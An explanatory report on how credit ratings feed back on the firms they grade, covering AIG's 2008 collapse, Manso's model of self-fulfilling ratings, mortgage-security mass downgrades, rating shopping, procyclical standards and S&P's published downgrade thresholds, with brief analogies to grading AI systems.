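Demands rose by $8.6 billion between the Friday and the Monday, and the French bank Société Générale accounted for more than $5.5 billion of the increase. McDonald and Paulson attribute the increase to the downgrade, though falling prices after Lehman's bankruptcy may explain some of it. On 16 September the Federal Reserve pledged an $85 billion loan, and the government took a 79.9 percent stake in AIG, according to a timeline by the news organisation ProPublica.

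The House Oversight Committee (2012) says that the agencies downgraded AIG because of its rising collateral calls, and that the downgrade then set off more of them. The agencies were responding to a real shortage of cash, but the downgrade made it worse.

### Why the downgrade was not the only cause

Buyers of the swaps had already demanded $23.4 billion in collateral before the downgrade, almost three times what the downgrade added. AIG also faced a run in another business that had no rating triggers of this kind.

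AIG's life insurance companies lent bonds to banks and brokers, usually for a month, and took cash in return, which a sister company invested. Other securities lenders put much of the cash they receive into investments they can sell quickly, but at the end of 2007 AIG had 65 percent of it in securities exposed to house prices and mortgage defaults. This worked as long as new borrowers replaced those who returned their bonds and asked for their money back. In September 2008 too many asked at once, taking out $5.2 billion on 15 September alone and demanding $24 billion between 12 and 30 September.

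McDonald and Paulson compare this to a run on a bank, since each borrower had a reason to get out before AIG's cash ran out. All three agencies had already lowered AIG's rating by one notch in May, and fear of further cuts seems to have hurried the borrowers. But they could leave without a downgrade, so removing every trigger from AIG's contracts would not have stopped them.

AIG's losses were also real. AIG (2008) recorded $9.6 billion of impairment charges, or write-downs of investments, in its life insurance and retirement business for the first half of 2008. Securities lending eventually cost it about $21 billion and the CDO swaps more than $30 billion. Without the rescue, eight of its eleven largest life insurers involved in the lending would have ended 2008 with negative regulatory capital. AIG as a whole lost $99.3 billion that year, more than the $95.8 billion of shareholders' equity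 it had at the start.

AIG's executives had argued that their mortgage investments were "money good", meaning that prices had fallen only because buyers had disappeared and that the securities would eventually pay in full. McDonald and Paulson tested this by following the securities to October 2014. Of the CDOs that AIG had insured and the New York Fed's rescue vehicle then bought, 59 percent had been written down, by a total of 12 percent of their original face value. The executives were therefore wrong about full payment but partly right about prices, since owners who could wait did much better than those who had to sell in September 2008. The vehicle paid only 47 percent of face value for the CDOs in late 2008, and together with its sister vehicle for the securities-lending investments it eventually gained $9.5 billion.

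AIG's *Form 10-Q* (2008) for the third quarter says that collateral calls and securities lending had strained its cash before the downgrade. Its share price had also fallen from $22.76 on 8 September to $4.76 on 15 September. The downgrade probably affected when AIG ran out of cash more than whether it did.

### How a downgrade can make itself accurate

AIG had too many problems at once to show what a downgrade can do by itself. *Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings* (Manso, 2011) uses a mathematical model of a simpler company. The rating agency in the model is unbiased, never smooths its ratings and sees the same cash flows as everyone else. Even so, the company can have two possible ratings, either of which would be accurate.

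The company earns cash at a rate δ, which moves up and down at random. It pays interest *C* on its debt, and *C* is higher when its rating is lower. Its shareholders decide when to stop paying. They may put up with losses for a while in the hope that business will recover, but they give up and default once δ falls to some boundary δ_B. They choose the boundary that makes their shares worth the most, which means maximising

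E[ ∫ e^(−*rt*) (δ − (1 − θ)*C*) d*t* ],

where the integral runs from today until default, *r* is the interest rate for discounting future money and θ is the tax rate. The term in brackets is the cash left for shareholders after interest, allowing for the tax that interest saves.

Higher interest makes waiting for a recovery more expensive, so shareholders give up sooner and δ_B rises. A lower rating therefore makes default more likely.

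The agency chooses the levels of cash flow, *H*, at which the rating changes, so that each grade matches a fixed range of default probabilities. If shareholders will give up sooner, a company with the same cash flow is more likely to default, so the agency has to raise *H* for every grade.

An outcome is self-consistent, or an equilibrium, when the shareholders' boundary is their best choice given the ratings and the ratings are accurate given that boundary. Manso finds these outcomes by repeated calculation. He first supposes that the agency gives its best grade whatever the cash flow, works out when shareholders would default, then works out the accurate ratings for that behaviour, and repeats until nothing changes. This gives what he calls the soft outcome, with the highest ratings and the fewest defaults. Starting from the harshest possible ratings gives the tough outcome, with the lowest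 ratings and the most defaults. If both starting points lead to the same outcome, only one rating policy is accurate. This always happens when interest doesn't depend on the rating.

The invented company below shows how the two outcomes can differ. Grades run from 1, the best, to 4. Grade 1 is accurate if the company's yearly chance of default is below 2 percent, grade 2 if it is 2 to 5 percent, grade 3 if it is 5 to 10 percent, and grade 4 if it is higher. Each worse grade raises the interest the company pays, which raises its chance of default.

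| Grade the agency gives | Chance of default with that grade's interest | Accurate grade | Chance after a small shock | Accurate grade after the shock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.8% | 1 | 2.2% | 2 |
| 2 | 5.5% | 3 | 6.0% | 3 |
| 3 | 11.0% | 4 | 12.0% | 4 |
| 4 | 18.0% | 4 | 19.0% | 4 |

Before the shock, the agency's grade is correct if it is either 1 or 4. A grade of 2 or 3 would prove too generous, because the interest the company pays at that grade makes it riskier than the grade allows.

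Suppose the company has grade 1 and its sales dip slightly. Its chance of default rises from 1.8 to 2.2 percent, so grade 1 is no longer accurate. If the agency moves it to grade 2, the extra interest raises the chance to 6 percent, which calls for grade 3, and grade 3 in turn leads to grade 4. An agency that foresees this will cut the company by three grades at once, so a rise in risk of only 0.4 points can cause a three-grade downgrade without any mistake by the agency.

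Altman and Rijken's smoothing rule produces large rating changes because the agency has put off smaller ones. In a case like AIG's, the change is large because of what happens to the company after the downgrade, so quicker or more frequent reviews would not make it smaller.

### Manso's numbers

In his numerical example, Manso uses a company whose cash flow drifts back towards a long-run average of 1. The company pays interest of 0.75 after tax if it has the higher of two ratings, and 1.3 if it has the lower. The agency gives the lower rating when the chance of default over its horizon exceeds 20 percent. Bankruptcy destroys a fifth of the company's assets.

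This company has three self-consistent outcomes: soft, tough and one in between. The expected cost of bankruptcy, in today's money, is close to zero in the soft outcome and 10 percent of the value of the company's assets in the tough one, even though the company and its business are the same in both.

The size of the difference depends heavily on the penalty for a low rating. Interest of 1.3 is 73 percent higher than 0.75 and exceeds the company's average cash flow, so with a low rating the company loses money even in a normal year. A penalty this large is much closer to the triggers Moody's considers dangerous than to an ordinary pricing grid.

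The result also depends on how earnings behave. Manso proves that there is only one outcome if shocks to cash flow are permanent and proportional to its size (geometric Brownian motion, a standard assumption in finance). Ratings then change gradually. Multiple outcomes are therefore possible but not inevitable, and an agency would need a good model of a company's earnings to know whether they could occur.

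AIG fits the model only partly. Its triggers required it to provide cash at once, instead of paying higher interest, and its shareholders did not choose to default. In the model, shareholders can always cover a shortfall if they think the company is worth saving, but AIG could not find private lenders in time. Its losses also make it doubtful that its old AA-minus rating could still have been accurate in September 2008, even without the triggers.

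### What an agency should do about triggers

S&P at first left triggers out of most ratings. "To lower a rating because we might lower it makes little sense", it wrote in December 2001 (quoted in Manso). Manso objects that leaving triggers out makes ratings inaccurate, since two otherwise equal companies will default at different times if only one has triggers. In 2004, S&P reversed its position and accepted that ratings could reflect triggers.

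Moody's took a harder line in 2002. It said it would not hold back a downgrade because of a trigger, and would test whether companies with the most dangerous triggers could survive if all of them went off. Manso thinks this test may do harm. A company can fail it and still be safe as long as its rating stays high, like the invented company before its shock. If the agency downgrades such a company for failing, it has chosen the tough outcome over one that was equally accurate and less harmful.

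But his argument assumes the company's contracts are fixed. The energy companies Dynegy, El Paso and Williams were already refinancing debt to remove dangerous triggers when Moody's published its survey. A company that knows it will face a harsh test has a reason to do the same, and if it removes enough triggers, the tough outcome may disappear.

Competition between agencies can also decide which outcome occurs. Suppose two agencies compete to be more accurate, and the company's interest depends on the lower of their ratings. Either agency can then switch to the tough policy alone, which raises the company's interest and makes that agency's rating right and its rival's wrong, so only the tough outcome can last. If interest depends on the higher rating, only the soft outcome can last. Manso cites Wiemann's check of 50 loan contracts, in which 22 used the highest rating, 20 the lowest and 8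 an average, so neither rule was standard.

### The case for a small fee

Manso's most surprising conclusion is that a payment from the rated company can help. He imagines a small fee that the company pays continuously until it defaults. An agency that cares far more about its reputation than this fee won't give an inaccurate rating to earn it. But when two ratings would be accurate, the agency earns more by choosing the one that keeps the company from defaulting. In the invented example, it would choose grade 1 over grade 4 before the shock. After the shock, the fee makes no difference because only grade 4 is accurate.

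The argument holds only if the fee stays small compared with the value of the agency's reputation. Enron's case is consistent with this, since its fees were a tiny part of Moody's revenue. The argument may fail where a few large clients provide most of an agency's business. Manso cites He, Qian and Strahan, who found that agencies gave unduly favourable ratings to large issuers of mortgage securities. We can't use his model to work out when a fee becomes too large, because it assumes that the agency is honest.

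The fee is also only one way to get the result, which depends on the agency preferring that the company survive when two ratings are equally accurate. An agency funded by the public or by investors could follow the same rule if its mandate required it, without depending on the company for money.

A more serious limit is that the company in the model can't change how it runs its business. Manso concedes that if shareholders could choose riskier investments, the tough outcome might sometimes be better. For example, AIG's high ratings allowed it to sell swaps without covering small losses on them, which made it easier to build up a position it later couldn't pay for. If AIG had faced harsher ratings earlier, it might have sold fewer swaps.

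Manso also counts only the costs of bankruptcy, so in his model fewer defaults are always better. This may not hold if the company can hurt outsiders while it stays in business. In his numerical example, the soft outcome saves about 10 percent of the value of the company's assets. If keeping the company going caused outsiders extra harm worth more than that, the tough outcome would be better for society, though worse for the company and its lenders. The small fee would still lead the agency to choose the soft outcome, because the people harmed pay the agency nothing.

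Preventing harm to outsiders can also be a reason to keep a company from failing. McDonald and Paulson looked at the six banks to which AIG owed the most on its CDO swaps. None would have lost more than 10 percent of its equity if AIG had failed to pay. But to restore their earlier ratios of equity to assets by selling assets, the six together would have had to sell about $312 billion during a crisis. In September 2008, a rating agency that wanted to protect outsiders might therefore have made the same choice about AIG as one that wanted to keep its client. The two agencies could choose differently about a factory that pollutes a river, because its neighbours might be better off if it closed.

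An AI safety tier would have a cliff like AIG's only if many contracts, insurance policies or laws depended on the same tier, so that one step down made customers and regulators all act at once. Manso's feedback would also require a lower tier to make the system itself less safe, perhaps because the developer lost the income that paid for monitoring it. Without that feedback, only one tier would be accurate, and a fee from the developer could only tempt the assessor to give an inaccurate one. Even with the feedback, the case for a fee would hold only if no single developer provided much of the assessor's income, and if the people whom the system might harm were better off with it still in use.

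## Mortgage securities, 2004–2008: mass downgrades and standards that follow the cycle

The CDOs that AIG insured belonged to a much larger group of securities whose ratings collapsed in 2007 and 2008. Each was a slice, or tranche, of a pool of loans. Because junior tranches take losses first, a bank can create a AAA security from risky loans by placing enough junior tranches beneath it. Mortgage-backed securities are tranches of a pool of home loans. Many CDOs pooled tranches from other pools.

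In *The Credit Rating Crisis*, Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010) counted Moody's rating changes for all kinds of pooled securities, including those backed by car loans and other debts.

| Year | Downgrades | Average size, in notches | Upgrades |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2005 | 874 | 2.5 | 2,202 |
| 2006 | 986 | 2.5 | 2,748 |
| 2007 | 8,109 | 4.7 | 2,990 |
| 2008, to 22 September | 36,880 | 5.6 | 1,269 |

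A tranche that Moody's downgraded twice in a year counts as two downgrades. The average downgrade in 2008 was 5.6 notches in the paper's main table, but 5.8 in one passage of the paper and in Benmelech (2010), a summary with the same title. Almost a third of the 2008 downgrades were of AAA tranches.

In 2002, a bad year for corporate bonds, Moody's downgraded 30 percent of them, by an average of only 1.8 notches. In 2007 it downgraded just 7 percent of pooled securities, but cut them much further. Benmelech and Dlugosz take the size of the cuts as a sign that the original grades were too high. Size alone doesn't establish this, because a severe housing slump could also force large cuts to grades that were reasonable when the agency gave them.

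### July 2007

The agencies had months of warning before their mass downgrades in July 2007. By January, borrowers were behind on nearly 10 percent of subprime mortgages (loans to people with weak credit), up 68 percent in a year, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011). S&P downgraded 739 mortgage securities in the first half of 2007, spread over many days. On 10 July, Moody's cut 399 and S&P put 612 on watch, 498 of which it cut two days later. By the end of the month, S&P had downgraded more than 1,000 mortgage securities and almost 100 CDO tranches.

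Both agencies had issued unusually many ratings just before the downgrades. In the first week of July, S&P issued more than 1,500 new ratings of mortgage securities, nearly its monthly average for that spring. Moody's issued about 675 between 5 and 11 July, nearly double its recent weekly rate. The subcommittee suspected that the agencies had rushed the ratings to collect the fees but had no document proving it, and neither agency produced records that explained the timing of the downgrades.

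The banks may have caused some of the rush. On 5 July a banker at UBS wrote to a colleague that Moody's was meeting investment banks and seemed to be working out "when to start downgrading". A bank that knew this had a strong reason to get its remaining deals rated quickly. The agencies were still rating new securities days before they withdrew their confidence in hundreds of similar ones. The Washington Times (2007) reported that on 10 July the agencies also announced changes to how they graded subprime securities.

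Some of the ratings that failed were only months old. In April 2007 Moody's and S&P gave AAA ratings to three tranches of the CDO Vertical ABS CDO 2007-1. Six months later most of its tranches were below investment grade, and in 2008 the AAA tranches became worthless. In August 2007 Eric Kolchinsky, a managing director at Moody's, warned his superiors that the agency was already putting deals from the spring on watch and could not keep rating new ones the same way. Both agencies continued to rate new CDOs while their downgrades accelerated.

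### How one error spoiled thousands of grades

To rate a tranche, an agency has to estimate how bad the losses on the whole pool could get, which depends on whether borrowers default one by one or all together. Benmelech and Dlugosz set out a simple version of the calculation. Each of *n* loans defaults with probability *p*, and *p* itself changes with the economy. Once *p* is known, the defaults are independent. If *p* averages *p̄*, the share of loans that default has a variance of

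*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*) × Var(*p*).

The first term is the risk from individual borrowers' bad luck, and it shrinks towards zero as the pool grows. The second term is the risk that the economy worsens for all of them at once, and adding more loans does not reduce it. An agency that underestimates Var(*p*) will think a large pool is much safer than it is.

In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 loans, 10 percent default on average, and a defaulted loan pays nothing back. A middle tranche absorbs losses between 12 and 20 percent of the pool, and a AAA tranche absorbs losses beyond 20 percent. One analyst assumes that every loan has a 10 percent chance of default regardless of the economy. A second assumes a 5 percent chance in normal times and 30 percent in a housing slump, and gives the slump a one-in-five chance.

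| | First analyst | Second analyst |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average share of loans defaulting | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that the middle tranche loses anything | About 2% | 20% |
| Chance that the AAA tranche loses anything | Practically zero | 20% |

Both analysts could fit the same average default rate, but neither could learn much about the rest from records of years without a slump.

Now suppose a CDO buys the middle tranches of 100 such pools. The first analyst, who also treats the pools as independent, expects one or two of the 100 to suffer losses, so a thin cushion seems enough to make most of the CDO AAA. If the slump comes, 30 percent of the loans in every pool default. Each pool's AAA tranche loses an eighth of its value, but every middle tranche loses all of its value, so the CDO cannot pay anyone, even the holders of its own AAA tranche.

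Real CDOs were almost this concentrated. Benmelech and Dlugosz examined 534 CDOs that had pooled other securities between 2005 and 2007. The average one held about 150 securities, but mortgage and home equity securities made up 70 percent of its assets and tranches of other CDOs another 19 percent. About three-quarters of its holdings dated from 2005 and 2006.

Issuers also built their deals to fit the agencies' models. S&P let them use its software, the CDO Evaluator, which showed when a deal had "excess collateral" and how much they could remove without losing the target rating. Benmelech describes the result in a different set of CDOs, backed by company loans. The loans averaged about a B rating, yet more than 70 percent of the CDOs' value was initially rated AAA, and some 4,000 tranches followed nearly the same design. Securities built this way have little margin for error, so when the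 agency corrects an assumption, they all fall short of their rating's requirements at once, however often the agency has reviewed them.

A second agency's rating provided little protection, because the agencies mostly agreed. S&P and Fitch gave the same initial grade to 81 percent of the tranches that both rated, and the correlations between the three agencies' grades were all above 0.96. This agreement was weak evidence that the grades were right, because the agencies used similar methods and made similar mistakes.

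Deven Sharma, then S&P's president, said that virtually nobody had anticipated the fall in house prices. That is a reasonable defence for failing to forecast the fall, but a weaker one for a AAA rating, which is supposed to hold in bad conditions as well as expected ones. In 2003 two practitioners, van Deventer and Imai, had already warned that commonly used models ignored how an economic shock makes many borrowers default together.

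### Shopping for the highest grade

There is evidence that commercial pressure made the grades less accurate, although an honest mistake about correlation could explain the whole collapse. One form of this pressure is rating shopping, in which an issuer asks several agencies how they would rate a security and uses only the most favourable rating.

Benmelech and Dlugosz tested for this with about 28,000 rated tranches. If issuers shop for ratings, tranches with a single rating should do worse, because the other agencies may have offered lower ones. After allowing for the type of security and when it was issued, they found that tranches with one rating were 6.1 percentage points more likely to be downgraded than those with three, and their downgrades were larger. Tranches that only S&P had rated did worst. The raw figures show the opposite pattern, with 13 percent of tranches with one rating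 downgraded by January 2008, 16 percent with two and 22 percent with three, but complicated deals and deals from the worst years were more likely to have several ratings.

S&P's poor showing likely stems from its model for CDOs of corporate debt, which assumed no correlation between companies in different industries and so made high grades easier to get. When S&P updated its criteria in December 2005, it put tranches from 18 deals on watch, and only S&P had rated 14 of those deals.

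Shopping of this kind can't explain most of the collapse, however, because only about 6 percent of the tranches had a single rating. Among AAA tranches, the penalty for having one rating also disappeared in some versions of the statistical test.

Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found that AAA tranches of CDOs defaulted more often when both Moody's and S&P had rated them than when only one had. We would expect the reverse if issuers had simply shopped for the most favorable rating. The alternative explanation is catering, in which an agency relaxes its standards to avoid losing the deal. An issuer that can credibly threaten to drop an agency may then get two generous ratings, and counting ratings would not reveal the relaxed standards.

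### Adjustments beyond the model

A rating agency's committee can depart from the rating its model produces. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) compares the share of each CDO that one large agency's model would have rated AAA with the share that the agency did rate AAA. It covers 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007.

In a 2009 draft, Griffin and Tang report that the agency's model behaved much like a simple simulation they ran themselves, but its results were only loosely related to the final ratings, with a correlation of 0.49. The agency made the AAA share larger than the model implied in 84 percent of cases, and the average addition was 12.1 percent of the deal. CDOs that did badly in the model had the largest additions. In the worst fifth, the model would have rated 42.6 percent of the average deal AAA, but the agency rated 69.4 percent AAA.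 The best fifth had essentially no adjustment.

Committees are supposed to use judgement, and these might have had information that the model left out. Griffin and Tang found that the obvious explanations, such as an experienced manager or insurance on the deal, did not account for the adjustments. CDOs with larger upward adjustments also had more downgrades later. If the committees had been adding real information, their adjustments should have made the ratings more accurate.

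The agency also applied its AAA default standard leniently. Before April 2007, 91.2 percent of its AAA-rated CDOs met only its default standard for AA. Accounting for both departures, Griffin and Tang concluded that the average AAA tranche had only enough protection for a BBB rating.

Griffin and Tang (2011), in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, found a similar gap inside one agency. The department that rated new CDOs made more favourable assumptions than the department that monitored them afterwards, and neither the time between reports nor changes in the assets explained the difference. Deals with the most favourable assumptions were again more likely to be downgraded. The agency therefore had a more cautious opinion available from its own staff. The two departments had different financial incentives, which may explain the gap, but the comparison doesn't show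 what any analyst intended.

The AAA ratings look less accurate when judged by later downgrades than by actual losses. By early 2010, the agencies had cut more than 90 percent of the AAA subprime securities issued in 2006 and 2007 to below investment grade. Yet *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, a study of what mortgage securities eventually paid, puts the average loss on those rated AAA at 2.3 percent up to 2013 and calls their misrating modest. AAA subprime securities did particularly well.

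Both findings can be true. S&P's ratings concern the chance of default, so a tranche that loses 2 percent of its value has defaulted even though its owner gets nearly everything back. The hypothetical pool above shows why mortgage tranches could have small losses while CDOs made from them had large ones. The agencies may also have set ratings too high at first and then cut them too far.

### Whether standards follow the cycle

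Some critics make the broader charge that agencies relax their standards in good times and tighten them after trouble, amplifying both. Economists call such standards procyclical. A wave of downgrades in a recession is not enough to prove the charge, because borrowers do become riskier then. Critics would have to show that the same borrower would get a better grade in a boom than in a slump.

Ratings of mortgage securities in the years before the crisis are a good example of standards that follow the cycle. Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery (2010), in *MBS Ratings and the Mortgage Credit Boom*, studied 3,144 deals from 2001 to 2007, almost 90 percent of all subprime and similar deals in those years. They measured strictness by subordination, the share of a deal that ranks below a given grade. If an agency rates the safest $850 million of a $1 billion deal AAA, subordination below AAA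 is 15 percent. A deal backed by riskier loans should need more subordination for the same rating.

Average subordination on subprime deals rose until the end of 2004 and then stayed roughly level until mid-2007, even though the loans were getting worse. Ashcraft and his co-authors used a model of mortgage default to estimate how much riskier each year's loans were. After adjusting for this risk, they found that standards tightened from 2001 to 2004 and then loosened until mid-2007. The loosening coincided with the peak in the number of deals. Moody's told the Senate that it had raised its loss expectations by about 30 percent between 2003 and 2006. That claim is compatible with these results, since the risk of the loans could have risen faster than the agency's loss expectations.

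The ratings still contained useful information, because deals with more subordination had worse loans. But throughout the period, the agencies were too generous to deals with a high share of "low-doc" mortgages, for which borrowers had not fully documented their incomes. This pattern was visible in data available before the crisis.

Analysts at both agencies knew lending standards were slipping, and their firms had warned publicly about the mortgage market since 2003. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concluded that ignorance was not the main problem.

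### Why a good reputation may not be enough

Agencies have long argued that bad ratings would hurt their business, which depends on their reputation. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro's *Ratings Quality Over the Business Cycle* models how well this incentive works as conditions change. In the model, the value of a reputation depends on fees, how often the rated securities default, competition for analysts and what the agency expects to happen next.

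Suppose, using invented figures, that careful work on a deal costs an agency $300,000 in analysts' time and lost clients, and that the agency would lose $10 million if a careless rating came to light. If the security has a 5 percent chance of defaulting and exposing the rating, carelessness costs $500,000 on average, so the agency does the work properly. In a boom, defaults become rare and the chance falls to 1 percent. Even if the agency's reputation is now worth $20 million, carelessness costs only $200,000 on average, less than the careful work would. Careful work has also become more expensive, because banks are hiring analysts away.

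Accuracy should therefore fall in booms and recover in recessions, when defaults expose mistakes and there is less new business to lose. The loosening of mortgage standards after 2004 matches this prediction. Ashcraft and his co-authors say their results are not conclusive about incentives, and overconfidence about house prices would have produced much the same pattern.

### Corporate ratings

The evidence on companies is weaker. *Are credit ratings procyclical?* (Amato and Furfine, 2003) examined the US companies that S&P rated between 1981 and 2001. Across all the ratings, the state of the economy made very little difference after accounting for each company's size, debts, profits and the riskiness of its shares.

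They suspected that this result was misleading, because nobody had recently reconsidered many of the ratings in the data. When they looked only at ratings that S&P had just issued or changed, they found that S&P was more generous in booms and harsher in downturns than the companies' finances justified.

This second result is important for anyone relying on a new grade, but part of it may come from how the sample was chosen. A company that S&P has just downgraded in a recession may have had bad news that its accounts don't yet show, so its rating would look too harsh to anyone working from the accounts. This objection applies less to new ratings, because every newly rated company enters the sample whether its news is good or bad.

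Corporate ratings also performed well through the mortgage crisis. *The Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings* (deHaan, 2016) compared their performance before July 2007, during the following two years, and from then until 2013. It found that they became better at ranking companies by default risk, with almost no sign of decline in stability or timeliness. Since separate departments produced the corporate ratings, the failure of mortgage ratings seems to have come from conditions in the agencies' mortgage business, where new products were bringing in record revenues.

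The improvement is consistent with agencies taking more care after a scandal. deHaan cites earlier work by Cheng and Neamtiu, who found that corporate ratings had also improved from 2002, after the agencies were criticized over Enron.

Lenders nevertheless relied less on corporate ratings after the crisis. Interest rates on company loans followed ratings less closely, and fewer loan contracts tied the rate to a rating. deHaan attributes this to damaged reputations. Use of Fitch's ratings fell less than use of its rivals'. Fitch's corporate ratings were no more accurate, but it had attracted less of the blame for mortgage securities. If he is right, the market punished agencies for their mistakes, but late and partly by distrusting corporate ratings, which had not failed.

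### Countries in a crisis

Critics said that rating agencies in the 1997 East Asian crisis had been too generous and then too harsh. Ferri, Liu and Stiglitz (1999), in *The Procyclical Role of Rating Agencies*, report that Moody's cut Korea and Indonesia by six notches each and Thailand by five, all to below investment grade. Most of these cuts came after the crisis had begun. Ferri, Liu and Stiglitz compared the new ratings with the countries' economic fundamentals and concluded that the cuts were larger than the fundamentals justified. They suggest that the agencies, embarrassed at having missed the crisis, became severe to repair their reputations.

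The agencies explained the change differently, saying the crisis had taught them to pay more attention to short-term foreign-currency debt, which their old criteria had underweighted. Correcting such a mistake can look the same as overreacting, because both produce lower ratings than the old criteria would. Such a correction would also lower many countries' ratings at once, as the correction of the mortgage models did.

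There is a separate dispute about whether the downgrades made the crisis worse. Ferri and his co-authors point to the cliff effect at the edge of investment grade. In figures Moody's published in 1994, the whole drop from Aaa to Baa3, the lowest investment grade, added about one percentage point to a bond's yield, and the next two notches added another. They also cite research showing that rating changes in the crisis came before changes in the countries' borrowing costs.

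But *The Role of Rating Agencies in Financial Crises*, a set of case studies of the worst-hit countries, found that most of the downgrades came very shortly before the crisis ended, and some came after recovery had started. Downgrades that late could hardly have accelerated the crisis, though they could have slowed the recovery. Kaminsky and Schmukler report that Mora agreed that ratings were procyclical but doubted that the changes had raised borrowing costs. Kraeussl (2003), in *Do Credit Rating Agencies Add to the Dynamics of Emerging Market Crises*, found that across emerging markets more widely, ratings substantially affected the size and volatility of lending, and downgrades had the strongest effect.

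The agencies reacted more slowly when the Covid-19 pandemic began. Bloomberg's *Ratings Companies Reacted Slowly to Covid Crisis, Research Shows* (2021) describes a study of 603 rating actions on governments. S&P downgraded about 16 percent of the governments it rated in the six months after February 2020, compared with 25 percent in the six months after Lehman's bankruptcy. The agencies kept to the scheduled review dates, although the rules allowed them to act sooner.

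The study described this as a failure to keep ratings current, while a separate report by the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, a research organisation, said the agencies had done their job well. Rating through the cycle requires some hesitation of this kind, so agencies that avoid procyclical downgrades may again face complaints that they acted too late.

### From a grade to a boom or a bust

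Biased ratings amplify a boom only if people act on them, and buyers of subprime securities apparently did. Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2011) found in *Credit Ratings and Security Prices in the Subprime MBS Market* that prices followed ratings more closely than was justified by how well the ratings predicted default. Generous ratings would therefore have made subprime lending cheaper and encouraged more of it. Investors did not trust the ratings entirely, though. In the boom years, they demanded yield spreads about 10 percent higher on large issuers' securities than on similarly rated securities from small issuers, according to the trade publication HousingWire.

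In a downturn, downgrades affect prices mainly through forced selling. The Senate subcommittee says that investors had to sell mortgage securities that lost their investment grade in 2007, just as other buyers were disappearing. Showing that such sales push prices too low requires separating their effect from that of the bad news that caused the downgrade. *Regulatory Pressure and Fire Sales in the Corporate Bond Market* (Ellul, Jotikasthira and Lundblad, 2011) does this for corporate bonds. Because insurers' capital requirements depend on ratings, the insurers under the most regulatory pressure were the most likely to sell when a bond lost its investment grade. The bonds most exposed to this selling fell in price and later recovered, and bad news alone would not explain the recovery.

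The effect is not always large. Banque de France's *Are credit ratings procyclical?* found that the many corporate downgrades of 2020 did not significantly increase the capital requirements of the six largest French banks. It also notes that ratings are less procyclical than market measures of credit risk, such as the price of credit default swaps. Replacing ratings with market prices in rules and contracts could therefore make forced selling worse.

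The subcommittee thought the mass downgrades of 2007 were perhaps the most important immediate trigger of the financial crisis. NBER's *Evaluating the Role of Credit Ratings in the 2008 Crisis* (2018), which summarises the research on what mortgage securities eventually paid, questions whether the agencies' failure to see the risks set off the crisis. Small eventual losses weaken the case that the original AAA grades on mortgage pools caused the damage, but they don't rule out harm from the downgrades themselves, because forced sellers, as in AIG's case, could not wait to be repaid.

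The claim that ratings amplify booms and busts is therefore strongest for new ratings of fast-growing products with short records, such as subprime securities and the CDOs made from them. It is weak for most existing corporate ratings, which change too rarely to follow the economy closely. When rating governments, the agencies have behaved differently from one crisis to the next.

Many AI safety tiers could be downgraded at once, as mortgage securities were, if assessors based them on the same tests or the same assumption about how systems fail, and if developers could adjust their systems until they only just passed those tests. Standards could loosen in an AI boom only if assessors also earned much of their income from grading new systems while failures were too rare to expose careless grades.

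## S and P's published thresholds and rating-linked loans: do agencies act on warning signs?

After the mortgage crisis, S&P began telling companies in advance what would make it downgrade them. Most of its reports on US companies now include a downgrade threshold, a limit on some measure of the company's finances. In March 2011, for example, S&P said it could lower the BBB rating of the hotel company Marriott if spending or share buybacks brought Marriott's debt too close to 3.5 times its yearly earnings. Because S&P chose these warning signs, researchers can check whether it acts when they appear.

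Huang, Ozel and Wang (2025) studied more than 20,000 S&P reports from 2008 to 2020 in *The Determinants and Consequences of Financial Thresholds in Credit Ratings*. When a company crossed one of S&P's published thresholds, S&P downgraded it or worsened its outlook within a year in 32 percent of cases, compared with 18 percent for all companies. S&P was therefore more likely to act after a breach, but in most cases it did neither within a year.

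### How the thresholds work

S&P's main thresholds are a maximum ratio of debt to EBITDA and a minimum ratio of FFO to debt. EBITDA is a company's yearly earnings before interest, tax and the accounting charges for ageing assets. FFO, or "funds from operations", is roughly the cash the business produces after interest and tax. S&P adjusts the published accounts before calculating either ratio, for example by counting leases and pension promises as debt.

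S&P rarely published such limits before the crisis. They appeared in 9 percent of its reports in 2007 and 70 percent in 2012. Regulators and investors had asked for clearer explanations of ratings, and smaller agencies were advertising their openness.

S&P's thresholds resemble the limits, called covenants, that lenders write into loan contracts, but unlike covenants they are not binding. Their wording also gives S&P considerable discretion. In 2014 it said it could downgrade American Tower, which owns phone masts, if debt stayed above six times earnings or if funds from operations (FFO) fell below 12 percent of debt "on a permanent basis", which one bad year would not satisfy.

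Huang and colleagues used the language model Grok-2 to collect the thresholds from the section of each report on the company's outlook. They then checked 200 reports by hand, looking for two possible thresholds in each. The model found 41 thresholds correctly, missed three and reported six that were not there. They give its accuracy as 97.75 percent, but most of the 400 answers were cases where the model correctly reported no threshold. Of the 47 thresholds it did report, 13 percent were wrong. Mistakes like these would probably make companies that breached their thresholds look more like companies that didn't, so the true difference between the two groups may be larger than the one measured.

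Lower grades come with looser limits, as these averages for debt-to-EBITDA show.

| Grade | Company's actual ratio | S&P's maximum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AAA and AA | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| A | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| BBB | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| BB | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| B | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| CCC and CC | 6.8 | 6.8 |

The gap between the two columns is about 0.7 for every grade down to BB. But weaker companies' ratios swing more from year to year, so the same gap protects them less. Huang and colleagues therefore measure how tight a threshold is by dividing the gap by the usual swing in that company's ratio.

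### What S&P does after a breach

S&P took negative action after 31.6 percent of breaches and in 14.9 percent of cases without a breach. Part of the difference is because companies in breach are also weaker in other ways. After allowing for the companies' finances and recent changes in the two ratios, Huang and colleagues found that a breach raised the chance of negative action by 9.3 percentage points.

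Nearly two-thirds of S&P's negative actions fell on companies that had not breached a threshold in the previous year. The sample contains 2,132 yearly observations with a breach and 8,424 without, which works out at roughly 670 negative actions after a breach and 1,260 without one. S&P had often warned that this could happen. In 2013, for example, it told the electricity company PNM Resources that handling its regulators poorly could lead to a downgrade before any ratio got worse.

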